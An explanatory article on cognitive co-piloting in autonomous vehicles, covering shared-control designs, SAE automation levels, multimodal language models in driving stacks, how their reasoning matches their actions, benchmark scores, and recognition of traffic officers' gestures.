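# Cognitive co-piloting in autonomous vehicles: reading gestures, predicting pedestrians, following social conventions and sharing control

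## What cognitive co-piloting means and how a driving system works

Cognitive co-piloting is the idea that human-like judgement about people and machine precision should both shape how a vehicle drives. Drivers constantly take a glance, a wave or a half-step off the kerb as a sign of what someone will do next, and they slow down before anything has happened. *Distributed cognition for collaboration between human drivers and self-driving cars* (Plebe, Rosati Papini and colleagues, 2022) lists computation, responsiveness and multitasking as the advantages of driving software, and detecting things, understanding context and improvising as the advantages of people. That list is four years old, and the human advantages are the part most open to revision.

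Cognitive co-piloting has no agreed definition, and writers use the phrase for two different arrangements. In the first, the machine has human-like anticipation, and no person needs to take part in the driving. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), from researchers in the Netherlands, describes this arrangement and uses a "dual-process" approach, a term psychologists use for the split between quick intuition and slow deliberation. In the second, a human and a machine drive together and each makes up for the other's lapses. "Copilot" has this sense in *SAFe-Copilot* (2025), a framework for what roboticists call shared autonomy, and in MIT's *AI copilot enhances human precision for safer aviation* (2023), which describes a system that takes over from a distracted pilot. Evidence for one arrangement can count against the other. For example, if a car can tell by itself that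 an officer wants it to stop, there is less reason to keep a human involved.

Cognitive co-piloting depends on three claims: that machines can read people, that a human adds something the machine lacks, and that the two together perform better than either alone. Researchers can test the first on labelled video of gestures and crossings. To test the second, they have to find situations in which the machine fails and a person succeeds, then check that the person would actually be paying attention. The third is the most demanding to test, because a study must compare the human alone, the machine alone and the two together on the same roads.

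### The artificial co-pilot

Amparore, Beccuti and colleagues (2014) introduced an "artificial co-pilot" in *Cognitive Systems in Intelligent Vehicles*, as part of HoliDes, a research project co-funded by the European Union. The co-pilot was a model of a driver that would make decisions in a way based on human cognition. The HoliDes prototype focused mainly on the person driving. It used the surrounding traffic to estimate which manoeuvre the driver was about to attempt, and head and eye tracking, steering and pedal use to estimate whether the driver was distracted. It then displayed advice on a screen, for example that the driver could change lanes to the left or should slow down.

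Thirty people drove a simulator with this prototype and also with ordinary blind-spot and collision warnings, while a task on a side screen repeatedly drew their eyes off the road. They crashed ten times with the ordinary warnings and five times with the co-pilot. That is a good result, but with counts this small, a few unlucky runs could account for much of the difference. The test also compared two kinds of advice to a human driver, and the car never drove itself. AutoMate, a later EU project, aimed to extend the design from advice to control, so that drivers could take more or less control of the car.

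Plebe and colleagues focused their design on the partnership between driver and car. They started from distributed cognition, a theory Edwin Hutchins developed from ship navigation, in which thinking is spread across the crew, the charts and the instruments. They compare the partnership to that of a rider and a horse, where the rider signals through the reins and the horse still watches where it steps.

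In their version the reins are the pedals and the steering wheel. The software drives, and at each instant it picks a pair of numbers: the jerk *j* (how fast the acceleration changes) and the steering rate *r*. To choose them it first finds the openings that the traffic leaves, such as staying behind the car ahead or overtaking it. For each opening *d* it works out a value s_d(j, r), which is how good the best manoeuvre beginning with that pair would be, counting travel time, comfort, speed limits and the chance of staying within the opening. The overall score of a pair is

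s(j, r) = max over all openings d of [ w_d × s_d(j, r) ]

and the car carries out the pair with the highest score. The human comes in through the weighting. Pressing the accelerator favours the faster options, and turning the wheel to the left raises the weight of an opening on the left. Neither one moves the car directly.

In five simulator tests, the nudges worked as intended. The software chose to follow a car travelling close to the speed limit, but a push on the wheel or the accelerator made it overtake. When two cars were side by side ahead, a push on the wheel moved the car into the left lane, but a push on the accelerator had no effect because there was no faster option. When another car was passing on the left, the driver's input had no effect. These were demonstrations, and Plebe and colleagues did not measure whether the driver and software together drove better than either alone.

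The software's power to refuse a dangerous request also causes the design's main weakness, which Plebe and colleagues describe. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the software would stop forever, even when the driver can see that the gravel at the side is firm enough to drive on. As future work, they propose a "tight reins" mode in which the software gives way once the driver has insisted for long enough. Other designs already let the human override the software. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) describes a driving model that accelerates past a stop sign because a human prompt told it to, and presents this as a crucial capability. A car that shares control needs a rule for resolving disagreements, and it is hard to write one that lets a driver go around a fallen tree without also helping a driver run a stop sign.

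### From camera to brake

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h. The light is green, a person stands at the kerb, and a police officer next to the crossing raises an arm. The car covers about 14 metres a second, so from 45 metres away it would reach the crossing in a little over three seconds. A gentle stop, at 3 metres per second squared, takes about 32 metres, which leaves the car less than one second to decide to brake. Anticipation matters so much in town driving because a car that waits until someone steps out can only brake hard.

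*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes four stages in the classical design, which engineers call modular. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with their positions and speeds, and marks where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning works out a safe and comfortable path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

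At the crossing, perception may report two pedestrians, both with a speed of zero. Prediction then forecasts that they will keep standing still. Because the light is green and the lane is clear, planning keeps the speed and control holds the throttle. Each stage has worked correctly by its own measure, but the car drives through an officer's signal to stop because perception didn't pass the gesture on to prediction. The design makes such losses likely. According to *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), modules often pass on only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration, and errors accumulate from one stage to the next. Engineers can add a field for gestures, but it will cover only the gestures they thought of beforehand.

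End-to-end learning addresses the problem of handovers by training one system to go from sensor input to driving output, adjusting all of it together according to how good the driving is. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach from early networks that turned a camera picture straight into a steering command. Those networks had two defects. First, the same picture of a junction calls for different steering depending on whether the car is supposed to turn, so later systems took the route as an extra input. Second, a network that learns by copying good drivers gets few examples of a car in trouble, so once it drifts off the line it faces unfamiliar situations and its mistakes compound.

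The term "end-to-end" now covers much more than systems that turn camera images directly into steering, and Guan and colleagues think it is overloaded. Many current end-to-end systems still detect objects, draw maps and forecast movements as internal steps, but training tunes these steps to improve the final plan. The steps pass along long lists of learned numbers, which can carry information about a raised arm even if no engineer made a field for it. Whether they do depends on the training data and is hard to check. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) says these systems more closely resemble the way people perceive and act at once, but describes their lack of interpretability as a significant problem.

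Tesla's and Waymo's designs have become more similar. Tesla found human values hard to write down as code and replaced its old software with an end-to-end design, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes a middle course, described in its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). It trains its model end to end but has it also produce explicit objects and road maps that engineers and software can check, and a separate onboard program verifies each path before the car follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai argues that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, since a shortcut would help its newer rivals,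 but the researchers raise the same worry about checking. The newest systems of this kind are vision-language-action models, which produce text as well as a driving path.

### Who is the driver?

Whether the person or the system must notice the officer's arm depends on which of them is driving. The usual way to describe this division is a six-level scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. The standard sorts driving features by how they divide the work between system and person, and most of it can be understood by asking who is driving at a given moment.

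| Level | What the system does while it is on | Who is the driver? |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | At most warns, or steps in for a moment | The human |
| 1, driver assistance | Either steers or controls speed | The human |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | The human, who must supervise throughout |
| 3, conditional automation | Does the whole driving task within set conditions | The system, with a human ready to take over on request |
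| 4, high automation | Does the whole task within set conditions and can reach a safe stop unaided | The system; anyone inside is a passenger |
| 5, full automation | The same, wherever a typical human driver could manage | The system; anyone inside is a passenger |

The level describes the feature that is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. It also reflects the role the manufacturer designed for the person, regardless of what the person is doing, so someone who stops watching the road while cruise control holds the gap to the car ahead is still the driver. SAE International counts signalling and gesturing to other road users as part of the driving task, along with detecting and responding to what happens on the road. The human therefore deals with people outside the car at levels 1 and 2, which most people call driver assistance, while from level 3 upwards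 this is done by the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within its stated conditions.

The answer is hardest to keep clear at levels 2 and 3. A level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates, which can feel like a taxi ride, but the human has to catch events the system cannot recognise. At level 3 the person may look away but must resume driving after the car issues a takeover request, which J3016 calls a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person must also respond to an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension part, even without a request.

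Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, say the most serious ambiguity is between levels 1 and 3, which cover the cars people can buy. They expect newer level 2 systems that allow hands off the wheel to be even harder to tell from level 3. They also cite a survey, from before the first level 3 car reached the European market, in which 92 per cent of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car. Researchers also make mistakes about the levels. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) describes level 3 as requiring human supervision, which J3016 expressly does not require. Plebe and colleagues give emergency braking as an example of level 1, but J3016 leaves it off the scale because it acts only for a moment.

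Kim and colleagues also object that the levels leave little room for shared control. In the rider-and-horse car, for example, the human presses the pedals, although Plebe and colleagues regard their software as level 4, which would make the human a passenger. The bodies that maintain the scale seem to accept that it needs work, since the catalogue entry for ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the equivalent international edition, lists it as due for revision.

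J3016 assigns technical roles but not legal responsibility. That question has become pressing in China, where 70.5 per cent of new cars in the first part of 2026 had level 2 systems, as 郑 (2026) reports in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, while the first level 3 models run only in designated areas. 武 (2026), in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*, describes a draft traffic law that legislators took up in August 2026. It would penalise the manufacturer or importer for violations committed while automated driving is active. A car with only driver assistance would count as an ordinary car, and its driver would stay responsible. People in the industry already point to a difficult case for this rule, in which a system switches itself off just before a crash.

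### Scoring a machine that reads people

Most evidence on whether machines can read people comes as a score, and the commonest scores are precision, recall and F1. Take a hundred pedestrians at the kerb, of whom 20 are about to cross. A model raises 25 alarms, and 15 of them are right. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real crossers that the model found, 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The F1 score combines the two:

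F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The model also correctly predicted that 70 people would not cross, so its accuracy is 85 per cent, higher than its F1 score for crossing. But a model that never predicted a crossing would reach 80 per cent accuracy while missing every person who stepped into the road, and its F1 score for crossing would be zero. When a task has several classes, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each class. In this example the F1 score for "will not cross" is 0.90, so macro-F1 is about 0.79, and a reader who saw only that figure might not realise how much worse the model does on people who cross, the group that matters most.

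F1 also weights misses and false alarms equally. A second model that raised 16 alarms, 12 of them right, would have a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and the same F1 of 0.67. But it would miss eight crossing pedestrians, compared with five for the first model. On a road, a false alarm usually causes a needless slowdown, though a sudden one can lead to a rear-end collision. A miss can kill someone, so it is worth checking recall separately whenever a paper reports it.

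Many tests of general-purpose models are zero-shot, meaning that the model had no training examples for the task. A researcher might show a model a picture of a traffic officer and ask what the officer wants the car to do, without first training it on officers' signals. The model may still have seen pictures of officers in its general training, so the material isn't necessarily new to it. A poor zero-shot result doesn't show how well the model would do after training on the task. Good zero-shot results are especially important for driving, because no one can collect examples of every gesture a person might make at the side of a road.

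## How multimodal language models are connected to a driving system

A multimodal language model takes images or video together with text and produces text, but a car needs an updated path several times a second. To connect the two, engineers have to convert camera frames into a form the model can process and the model's output into actions the car can carry out.

### From camera frames to a path

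The chip maker NVIDIA describes the full process for one model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). A language model works on tokens, which in ordinary text are words or fragments of words, so the first step is to convert each picture into tokens. Alpamayo-R1 divides a frame of 448 by 280 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide and computes a list of numbers to describe each square. It then halves the resolution of that grid in both directions, which leaves 16 by 10 tokens, or 160 for the frame.

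More tokens mean a slower answer. Seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for a single instant, and the model also needs earlier frames to tell who is moving. NVIDIA therefore offers another encoder that merges all seven cameras into 288 tokens per instant, with little loss on its driving measures. But those measures average over a lot of ordinary driving, so they may not reflect the loss of a detail as small as a gesture. NVIDIA's tests used two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. In a frame 448 pixels across, an outstretched arm 45 metres away would span two or three pixels in the wide camera and about 13 in the telephoto, both less than the width of one square.

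The prompt comes next and can include a route instruction such as "turn left". The model also receives the car's recent motion as tokens. It then generates its output one token at a time. The sequence runs from images to motion to written reasoning to path, and this order matters because each new token depends on everything before it. In one of NVIDIA's examples, at an all-way stop, the model writes that the car must stop because of the stop sign and yield to a black SUV and a white pickup.

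The path consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, each with an acceleration and a curvature, so that a real car can follow it. Writing it as text would take 128 tokens, so a smaller network produces it instead, starting from random numbers and refining them in ten steps using the images, the motion and the written reasoning. In NVIDIA's road tests, the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

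### Four uses for the output

The simplest way to use a multimodal language model is to ask it a question about a scene. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's work, Vanhoucke shows a model a parking sign and asks whether the car can park there on a Wednesday at 4 pm. The model answers that it can, for up to an hour. Signs that combine days, hours and exceptions are tedious to cover with hand-written rules, but a general model can often read them without special training. However, the model's answers are not connected to the car's controls, and a model that answers well may still drive badly.

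A model can also suggest a manoeuvre to a separate planner, or just give it a hint. The planner still controls distances and speeds, which language models handle poorly, and it can reject a bad suggestion. But a hint reduces a complicated scene to a few words or numbers, and the planner must have learned how to use it. *AdaDrive* (2025) describes a version that saves computing by running the language model only when a scheduler calls for it, while a lightweight planner handles the rest of the driving. The scheduler therefore has to recognise an unusual scene before the language model, which is better suited to such scenes, has processed it.

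A slow model can label data and teach smaller models because both happen before the car drives. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and then trains compact "student" models to imitate them. NVIDIA used language models to help label 700,000 video clips with a driving decision and its cause. The labelling model could use only the two seconds before a decision to find its cause, because earlier datasets included explanations that attributed a driver's braking to events that hadn't happened yet.

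The student model can learn errors in its labels, and these can be common. For *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mapped which objects in a street scene were affecting the car, and human reviewers had to edit 46 per cent of the 3,189 maps. Each map contains many judgements, so one that needed an edit could still be useful, but without the reviewers the mistakes would have ended up in the training data or test answers.

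The most direct use is to have the model output the car's path, as vision-language-action models do. Waymo's EMMA takes in camera images, a route command and the car's recent motion, and produces the points the car should pass through. Understanding AI describes it as a research prototype that wasn't ready for commercial use. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists LINGO-2, from the British company Wayve, as producing a description along with a path. Axios reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi all say the end-to-end networks they are developing are capable of humanlike reasoning.

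If the language model also plans the path, there is no handover at which a separate planner might lose the meaning of a gesture. But *ReCogDrive* lists three problems with paths written as text: output in the wrong format, movements that a car can't make, and slow generation. NVIDIA's separate path network is one way to address all three.

NVIDIA also tested whether the written reasoning improved the driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the model with reasoning left the drivable area in 11 per cent of runs, against 17 per cent for a version that output only a path. It had close encounters with other road users in 3 per cent of runs, against 4 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents was almost the same, at 0.87 km with reasoning and 0.86 km without. So reasoning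 helped the car stay on the road, but the evidence that it helped the car deal with other people is weak.

### A fast network beside a slow one

Waymo's design combines a fast driving network with a slower language model, a division the company compares to the psychological distinction between intuition and deliberation. The fast network fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data over time and outputs objects, their meanings and learned numerical representations. The language model, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then fine-tuned on its own driving data, works from camera images. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

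Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire in the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be physically clear, so a system that only looks for free space would drive past the flames. The language model can add a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives a second example, a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision. It also explains that the language model only gives hints because such models are "too slow for real-time control" and don't have enough spatial awareness on their own.

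This arrangement keeps the car responsive even when the language model is late or wrong. The component that combines the two is difficult to train, because it has to learn when a hint should outweigh the quick network's output, and the scenes that show this are rare. Waymo's separate validation layer is a partial safeguard, since it blocks any path that breaks a physical limit or traffic law or risks a collision. But if the language model misreads an officer who is holding back traffic at a green light, the resulting path could still pass those checks. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives figures for how often the hints are right.

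### What a two-second answer costs

At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres each second, so it travels about 27 metres before a two-second answer arrives. If the answer takes 99 milliseconds, as NVIDIA's does, the car travels about 1.3 metres.

In the crossing example from the previous section, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 45 metres away when an officer raises an arm. If the car holds its speed for two seconds while a model interprets the gesture, it has 17 metres left and must brake at about 5.6 metres per second squared to stop in time, nearly twice the rate of a gentle stop. A car can do that on a dry road, but the driver behind may not be ready.

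The car can instead slow down while it waits for the slow model's answer. If the quick network starts braking gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, as soon as it detects a person in the road with an arm up, the car will be about 20 metres from the crossing and down to 39 km/h when the answer arrives. It can then stop by braking at less than 3 metres per second squared. If the officer was waving the car through, it has lost a second or so. A fast-and-slow design can therefore handle some urgent gestures, provided the quick network reacts to a gesture that might matter before the system has worked out what it means.

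Other decisions can wait two seconds with no special arrangement. These include interpreting an officer's signal before a stationary car pulls away, choosing a different route round a closed street, reading a parking sign and planning for an obstruction 150 metres ahead. Braking for a person who has just stepped out or reacting to a car that cuts in can't wait. A slow answer can also be out of date, because an officer can change from "come" to "stop" in well under two seconds. A system that acts on slow answers therefore has to check that the scene still matches the one the model processed.

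### Whether the explanation matches the action

A driving model's written reasoning may not have caused the car's action, though it is attractive because it seems to let people check why the car acted. Waymo lists rationales among its model's outputs, and NVIDIA gives interpretability as one reason for adding text. In a model like NVIDIA's, the path depends on the images and the car's recent motion as well as on the text. Training rewards the model for text that resembles a good explanation and a path that resembles good driving, so it can do well on both without using the text to produce the path, much as a person can act on habit and supply a sensible reason afterwards.

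Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They kept the camera images the same, changed the model's own written reasoning, and measured how far the path moved. One kind of edit reversed the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". Others pasted in a decision from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless characters, or deleted it. Any change of wording can shift the output a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

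effect of changed meaning = path shift after the edit − path shift after a paraphrase

Editing the model's stated reasoning changed its path much less than blanking out the cameras did, across different designs and two driving datasets. Blanking the cameras removes nearly all the information the model has, so a small ratio alone doesn't prove that the text has no influence. The result is also partly reassuring, because one of the edits replaced a decision to stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk with a statement that the way was clear, which nobody would want a car to obey. But if the path stays the same when the stated reason changes, the stated reason can't explain the path.

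In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. They threw out scenes where a trace remained, like the glow of a tail light, and ran the model again to see whether its text and path changed. They conclude from both experiments that the models' reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving. They also describe earlier work by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with different inputs missing. Those models still planned well without written reasoning, and even without images, but planned worse without the background text in the prompt.

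NVIDIA ran into a related problem when it rewarded its model in training only for good reasoning, as graded by another AI model. The reasoning score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of cases in which the text and the path agreed fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised that share to 0.85 and also brought the path closer to the human driver's. This makes the text more useful as a description of what the car is about to do, but it doesn't show that the car acts for the stated reason, because the measure only checks whether the text and the path match.

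### Scores on driving questions

Chembu and colleagues addressed the same issue with questions about street scenes. They sort what is visible by whether it affects the car. A green light is "active" because it is why the car is proceeding. A pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is "dormant" because one step would change what the car must do, and a van parked out of the way is a "distractor". From 850 real scenes, they built 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and 1,000 reference paths for altered versions of the scenes.

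Of the ten driving models and three general-purpose models tested, the best answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly and four scored below chance. Guessing would get about 46 per cent, because five-sixths of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four. The driving models scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower than the general models that shared their language component, so training for driving had reduced their general understanding somewhat. Across models, scores on the questions were not statistically related to how well a model adjusted its path when the scene changed. A modest relationship could easily go undetected with so few models, but the result fits what Manalu and colleagues found by a different method.

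Two earlier benchmarks cover broader driving knowledge. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents VLADBench, which has 12,000 questions in 29 tasks, from reading road markings to interpreting a pedestrian's gesture about who goes first. The best of the existing models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 58 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56. Both did worse at judging what other road users intended, scoring 54 and 48. Answering in the required format counts for 20 per cent of these scores, so they aren't pure measures of understanding. All of the models are several generations old, and the scores are best read as a record of early 2025.

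*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, by Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, introduces DriveQA, a set of questions modelled on the written test for a driving licence. It has about 26,000 text questions drawn from the driver's handbooks of every US state and Washington DC, plus picture questions made in a driving simulator. GPT-4o identified 94 to 95 per cent of traffic signs correctly, but only 51 to 60 per cent of its answers about who should go first at a junction were right, depending on the layout and the camera angle. Right of way depends on where several cars are and where each is heading, whereas recognising a sign requires matching only one object.

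Training on the questions raised the score of a small model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) from 42 to 87 per cent on the picture questions. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the simulator's images, although Wei and colleagues also report better results on real driving data after the training.

Current models are much stronger, but a high average can hide the errors that matter most on a road. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time. The paper also calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four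 variants four times, and the average for the top five was 85.8 per cent.

The questions have nothing to do with driving, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than in everyday use. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 91 per cent of the original questions right. But the models mostly failed at skills that are critical for a driving system. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of wrong answers, and the largest group, 31 per cent of the total, involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image.

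Extra thinking time did little to fix this. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistent score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on visual ones. That is a problem for the slow half of a fast-and-slow design, because two seconds of deliberation may help a model work out how a burning car affects the route but may do little to help it see which way an officer is pointing.

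Asking the model again may not help either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, was right 97.8 per cent of the time on one try, and at least one of four tries was right only 97.9 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it nearly always made the same mistake each time. At that error rate, a car that consulted a model 50 times a day would get about one wrong answer a day, and a majority vote over repeated tries would rarely correct it.

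## Recognising gestures and traffic officers' commands

A traffic gesture is a body movement that a person makes to tell another road user something, such as an officer's command to stop or a pedestrian's wave of thanks. To act on one, a car has to determine whether the movement is a gesture at all (the person may just be adjusting a hat), what it means, whether it is meant for this car or one in the next lane, and whether the person has the authority to give the instruction. A passer-by, unlike an officer, can't overrule a green light, but a car should probably still stop for one who is waving both arms in alarm.

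Most of the systems below only interpret what a gesture means, and researchers test them on video in which the other questions hardly arise. A high score on such video is weak evidence of how well a car would cope at a junction with two officers, a cyclist and a man hailing a taxi.

*Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) distinguishes a person's self-intention, what they are about to do, from their cross-intention, what they want someone else to do. When a woman steps off the kerb with her palm raised, her self-intention is to cross and her cross-intention is for the car to stop. The officer in the earlier crossing example intends to stay put and wants the car to stop, so a car that only forecasts the officer's movement would miss the command.

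Bossen and colleagues also separate formally directed scenes, where an officer controls the traffic, from informal ones, where nobody is in charge. In an informal scene, people may signal their own plans, ask about the driver's, or warn of something the driver can't see. Bossen's master's thesis, *Enhancing Visual-Language Models in Zero-Shot Pedestrian Navigation Gesture Recognition* (2025), describes a clip in which a bus driver puts out a hand to warn a biker about a pedestrian the biker can't see. The biker stops, the pedestrian waves the biker on, and the biker nods for the pedestrian to cross. A classifier that had learned only standard signals would probably miss the bus driver's warning, because the gesture doesn't look like a standard stop signal.

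### Rare gestures and deadlocks

Explicit gestures are uncommon. Bossen and colleagues cite a study that found explicit communication from pedestrians in 2.7 per cent of road crossings. *Gesture Matters* (Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat, 2026) cites another that put explicit gestures below 2 per cent, although almost 90 per cent of pedestrians in that study gave a smaller cue, such as turning their head or eyes, before crossing. A car that ignored all explicit gestures would therefore lose very little on an average driving score.

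The few cases where a car must read gestures are often ones that no rule settles, such as the deadlocks Mahdi and colleagues describe, in which people have to work out who goes first with a look or a hand gesture. According to Bossen, a car that cannot determine what a pedestrian wants tends to stop completely and wait, while the pedestrian may be waiting for the car. Mahdi and colleagues also cite a study in Qatar in which human drivers yielded 2.8 times as often when the pedestrian gestured to them. In *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area*, Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues studied recordings of ordinary driving in which drivers yielded to pedestrians. They argue that self-driving vehicles need more social awareness because right of way is often unclear.

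Driverless cars may change how often people gesture. In a virtual-reality study that Mahdi and colleagues cite, pedestrians gestured in 70 per cent of their encounters with automated vehicles. That is far above the rate on real streets, though the experiment itself may explain some of the gap. Bossen and colleagues ask whether people will use the same gestures once they know no human is driving. For example, people will order robotaxis by phone and have no reason to hail them.

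### Reading an officer's arms

Officers' commands are the easier case in one respect, because there is a fixed list of them. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) describes a system that recognises the eight hand signals Chinese traffic police use to tell drivers to stop, go forward, turn left, wait to turn left, turn right, change lanes, slow down or pull over. A ninth class, "inactive", covers an officer who isn't signalling.

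The system starts by finding the officer's joints. Google's MediaPipe software locates the body in each video frame, and the system keeps 17 points, including the shoulders, elbows and wrists. For each joint it stores five numbers:

x = [u, v, c, Δu, Δv]

Here u and v give the joint's position, c is MediaPipe's confidence in that position, and Δu and Δv are the changes in u and v since the previous frame. The system measures positions from the middle of the torso and divides them by the torso's size, so an officer's distance from the camera has little effect on the values.

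MediaPipe still guesses a position when a wrist is blurred or out of sight, and a wrong wrist can turn one command into another. So RSC-GestureNet gives each joint a reliability score r between 0 and 1:

r = σ( f(c, speed of the joint, m) )

The value m marks a missing joint, f is a small network, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A wrist that jumps across the frame with low confidence should get a score near 0. The system scales each joint's data by this score before passing information between joints, a step Li and colleagues call reliability gating.

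The exchange takes place over a graph, in which the joints are points and the links between them control how much each joint influences the others. The links are the sum of three parts:

A = A_s + α × A_u + β × softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

A_s is the physical skeleton, in which a wrist connects to an elbow. A_u gives extra weight to the shoulders, elbows and wrists, because they carry most of a command's meaning. The last part contains links that the model computes separately for each example, such as one between the two wrists, which move together in some signals although no bone connects them. The numbers α and β set the balance between these parts.

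The model then analyses how the pose changes over time, using only current and past frames. It processes 32 frames, about 2.1 seconds of video, and produces a new output every four frames, or 0.27 seconds. Many gesture tests supply a whole clip, including the end of the movement, which a car at a junction doesn't have yet.

In training, the model pays an extra penalty for reading "stop" as a command to move:

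loss = classification error + 0.12 × boundary error + 0.18 × (probability given to moving when the true signal is "stop")

The boundary error trains the model to detect when one command changes to another. Suppose the officer is signalling stop, and the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.6, "forward" 0.2, "left turn" 0.1 and "inactive" 0.1. The ordinary classification error is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, before any weighting for rare classes. The extra penalty adds 0.18 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.054. This is small beside the classification error, but when Li and colleagues removed the penalty from an earlier version of the model, its macro-F1 fell from 90.3 to 86.9 per cent, the largest drop from removing any single part.

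Finally, the system can abstain, issuing a command only if its last K answers agree and its confidence exceeds a threshold. This requires accurate confidence, so Li and colleagues adjust the model's outputs to make answers with 80 per cent confidence, for example, right about 80 per cent of the time. In the main tests K was 1, so the agreement rule had no effect, and the threshold was 0.51, so the system abstained only when its confidence was about 50 per cent or lower. Higher values of K made commands steadier but later.

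### What 93 per cent means at a junction

On the official test videos of CTPGesture, a public dataset of Chinese traffic officers, RSC-GestureNet reached 93.3 per cent accuracy and 91.7 per cent macro-F1. On average, it first identified the command correctly 0.153 seconds after a signal began. A model that always predicted "inactive" would have reached 56.6 per cent accuracy and 8 per cent macro-F1.

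Two older designs for recognising traffic officers' gestures, which Li and colleagues rebuilt from published descriptions, scored 88.5 and 87.6 per cent macro-F1. A much plainer network scored 88.3 per cent, and 91.2 per cent with the same confidence adjustment. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the adjustment, with the reliability gating and the skeleton graph adding less. Abstaining more often also lowers the error rate, from 6.2 per cent of answers when the system answers in 99 per cent of cases to 3.2 per cent when it answers only the 90 per cent it is surest of.

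"Stop" was the weakest class, with an F1 of 85.7 per cent. The model recognised 91 per cent of the 513 "stop" examples, classified 8.5 per cent as "inactive" and mistook about three for other commands. Li and colleagues regard "inactive" as the better kind of mistake, since the model rarely reads "stop" as "go". But the light is green at the crossing in the earlier example, and a car that detects no signal from the officer will follow the light. Reading "stop" as "inactive" could be just as dangerous there as reading it as "forward", yet the training penalty is aimed at commands to move. About one in five of the model's "stop" classifications was a false alarm.

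The 0.153 seconds is only the time the recogniser takes to settle on a command. Li and colleagues say it excludes decoding the video, finding the joints, planning and braking. At 50 km/h the car travels about two metres in that time, and it travels further during the excluded steps.

The videos also differ from real street scenes. MediaPipe found a body in 99.6 per cent of the frames, and every person in the dataset is an officer giving one of eight prescribed signals or standing by. When Bossen ran a related MediaPipe model on outdoor clips of one person standing up to 20 metres away, it found the body in 86 per cent of frames and each hand in fewer than half. Li and colleagues tested their own system on three of the original videos by darkening them and detecting the joints again, and macro-F1 was 81 per cent.

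Distance may be the hardest limit. Bossen recorded a participant waving at a camera from various distances and ran another common joint-finding program on the recording. Its detections were confident up to 10 metres, but it lost the waving arm at 15 and failed beyond that. By Bossen's calculation, a car at 50 km/h needs 14.5 metres to stop even when braking hard, so with that range it would recognise the officer only when it was too late for anything but an emergency stop. A better detector or a telephoto camera would extend the range, but high accuracy on nearby officers doesn't solve this problem.

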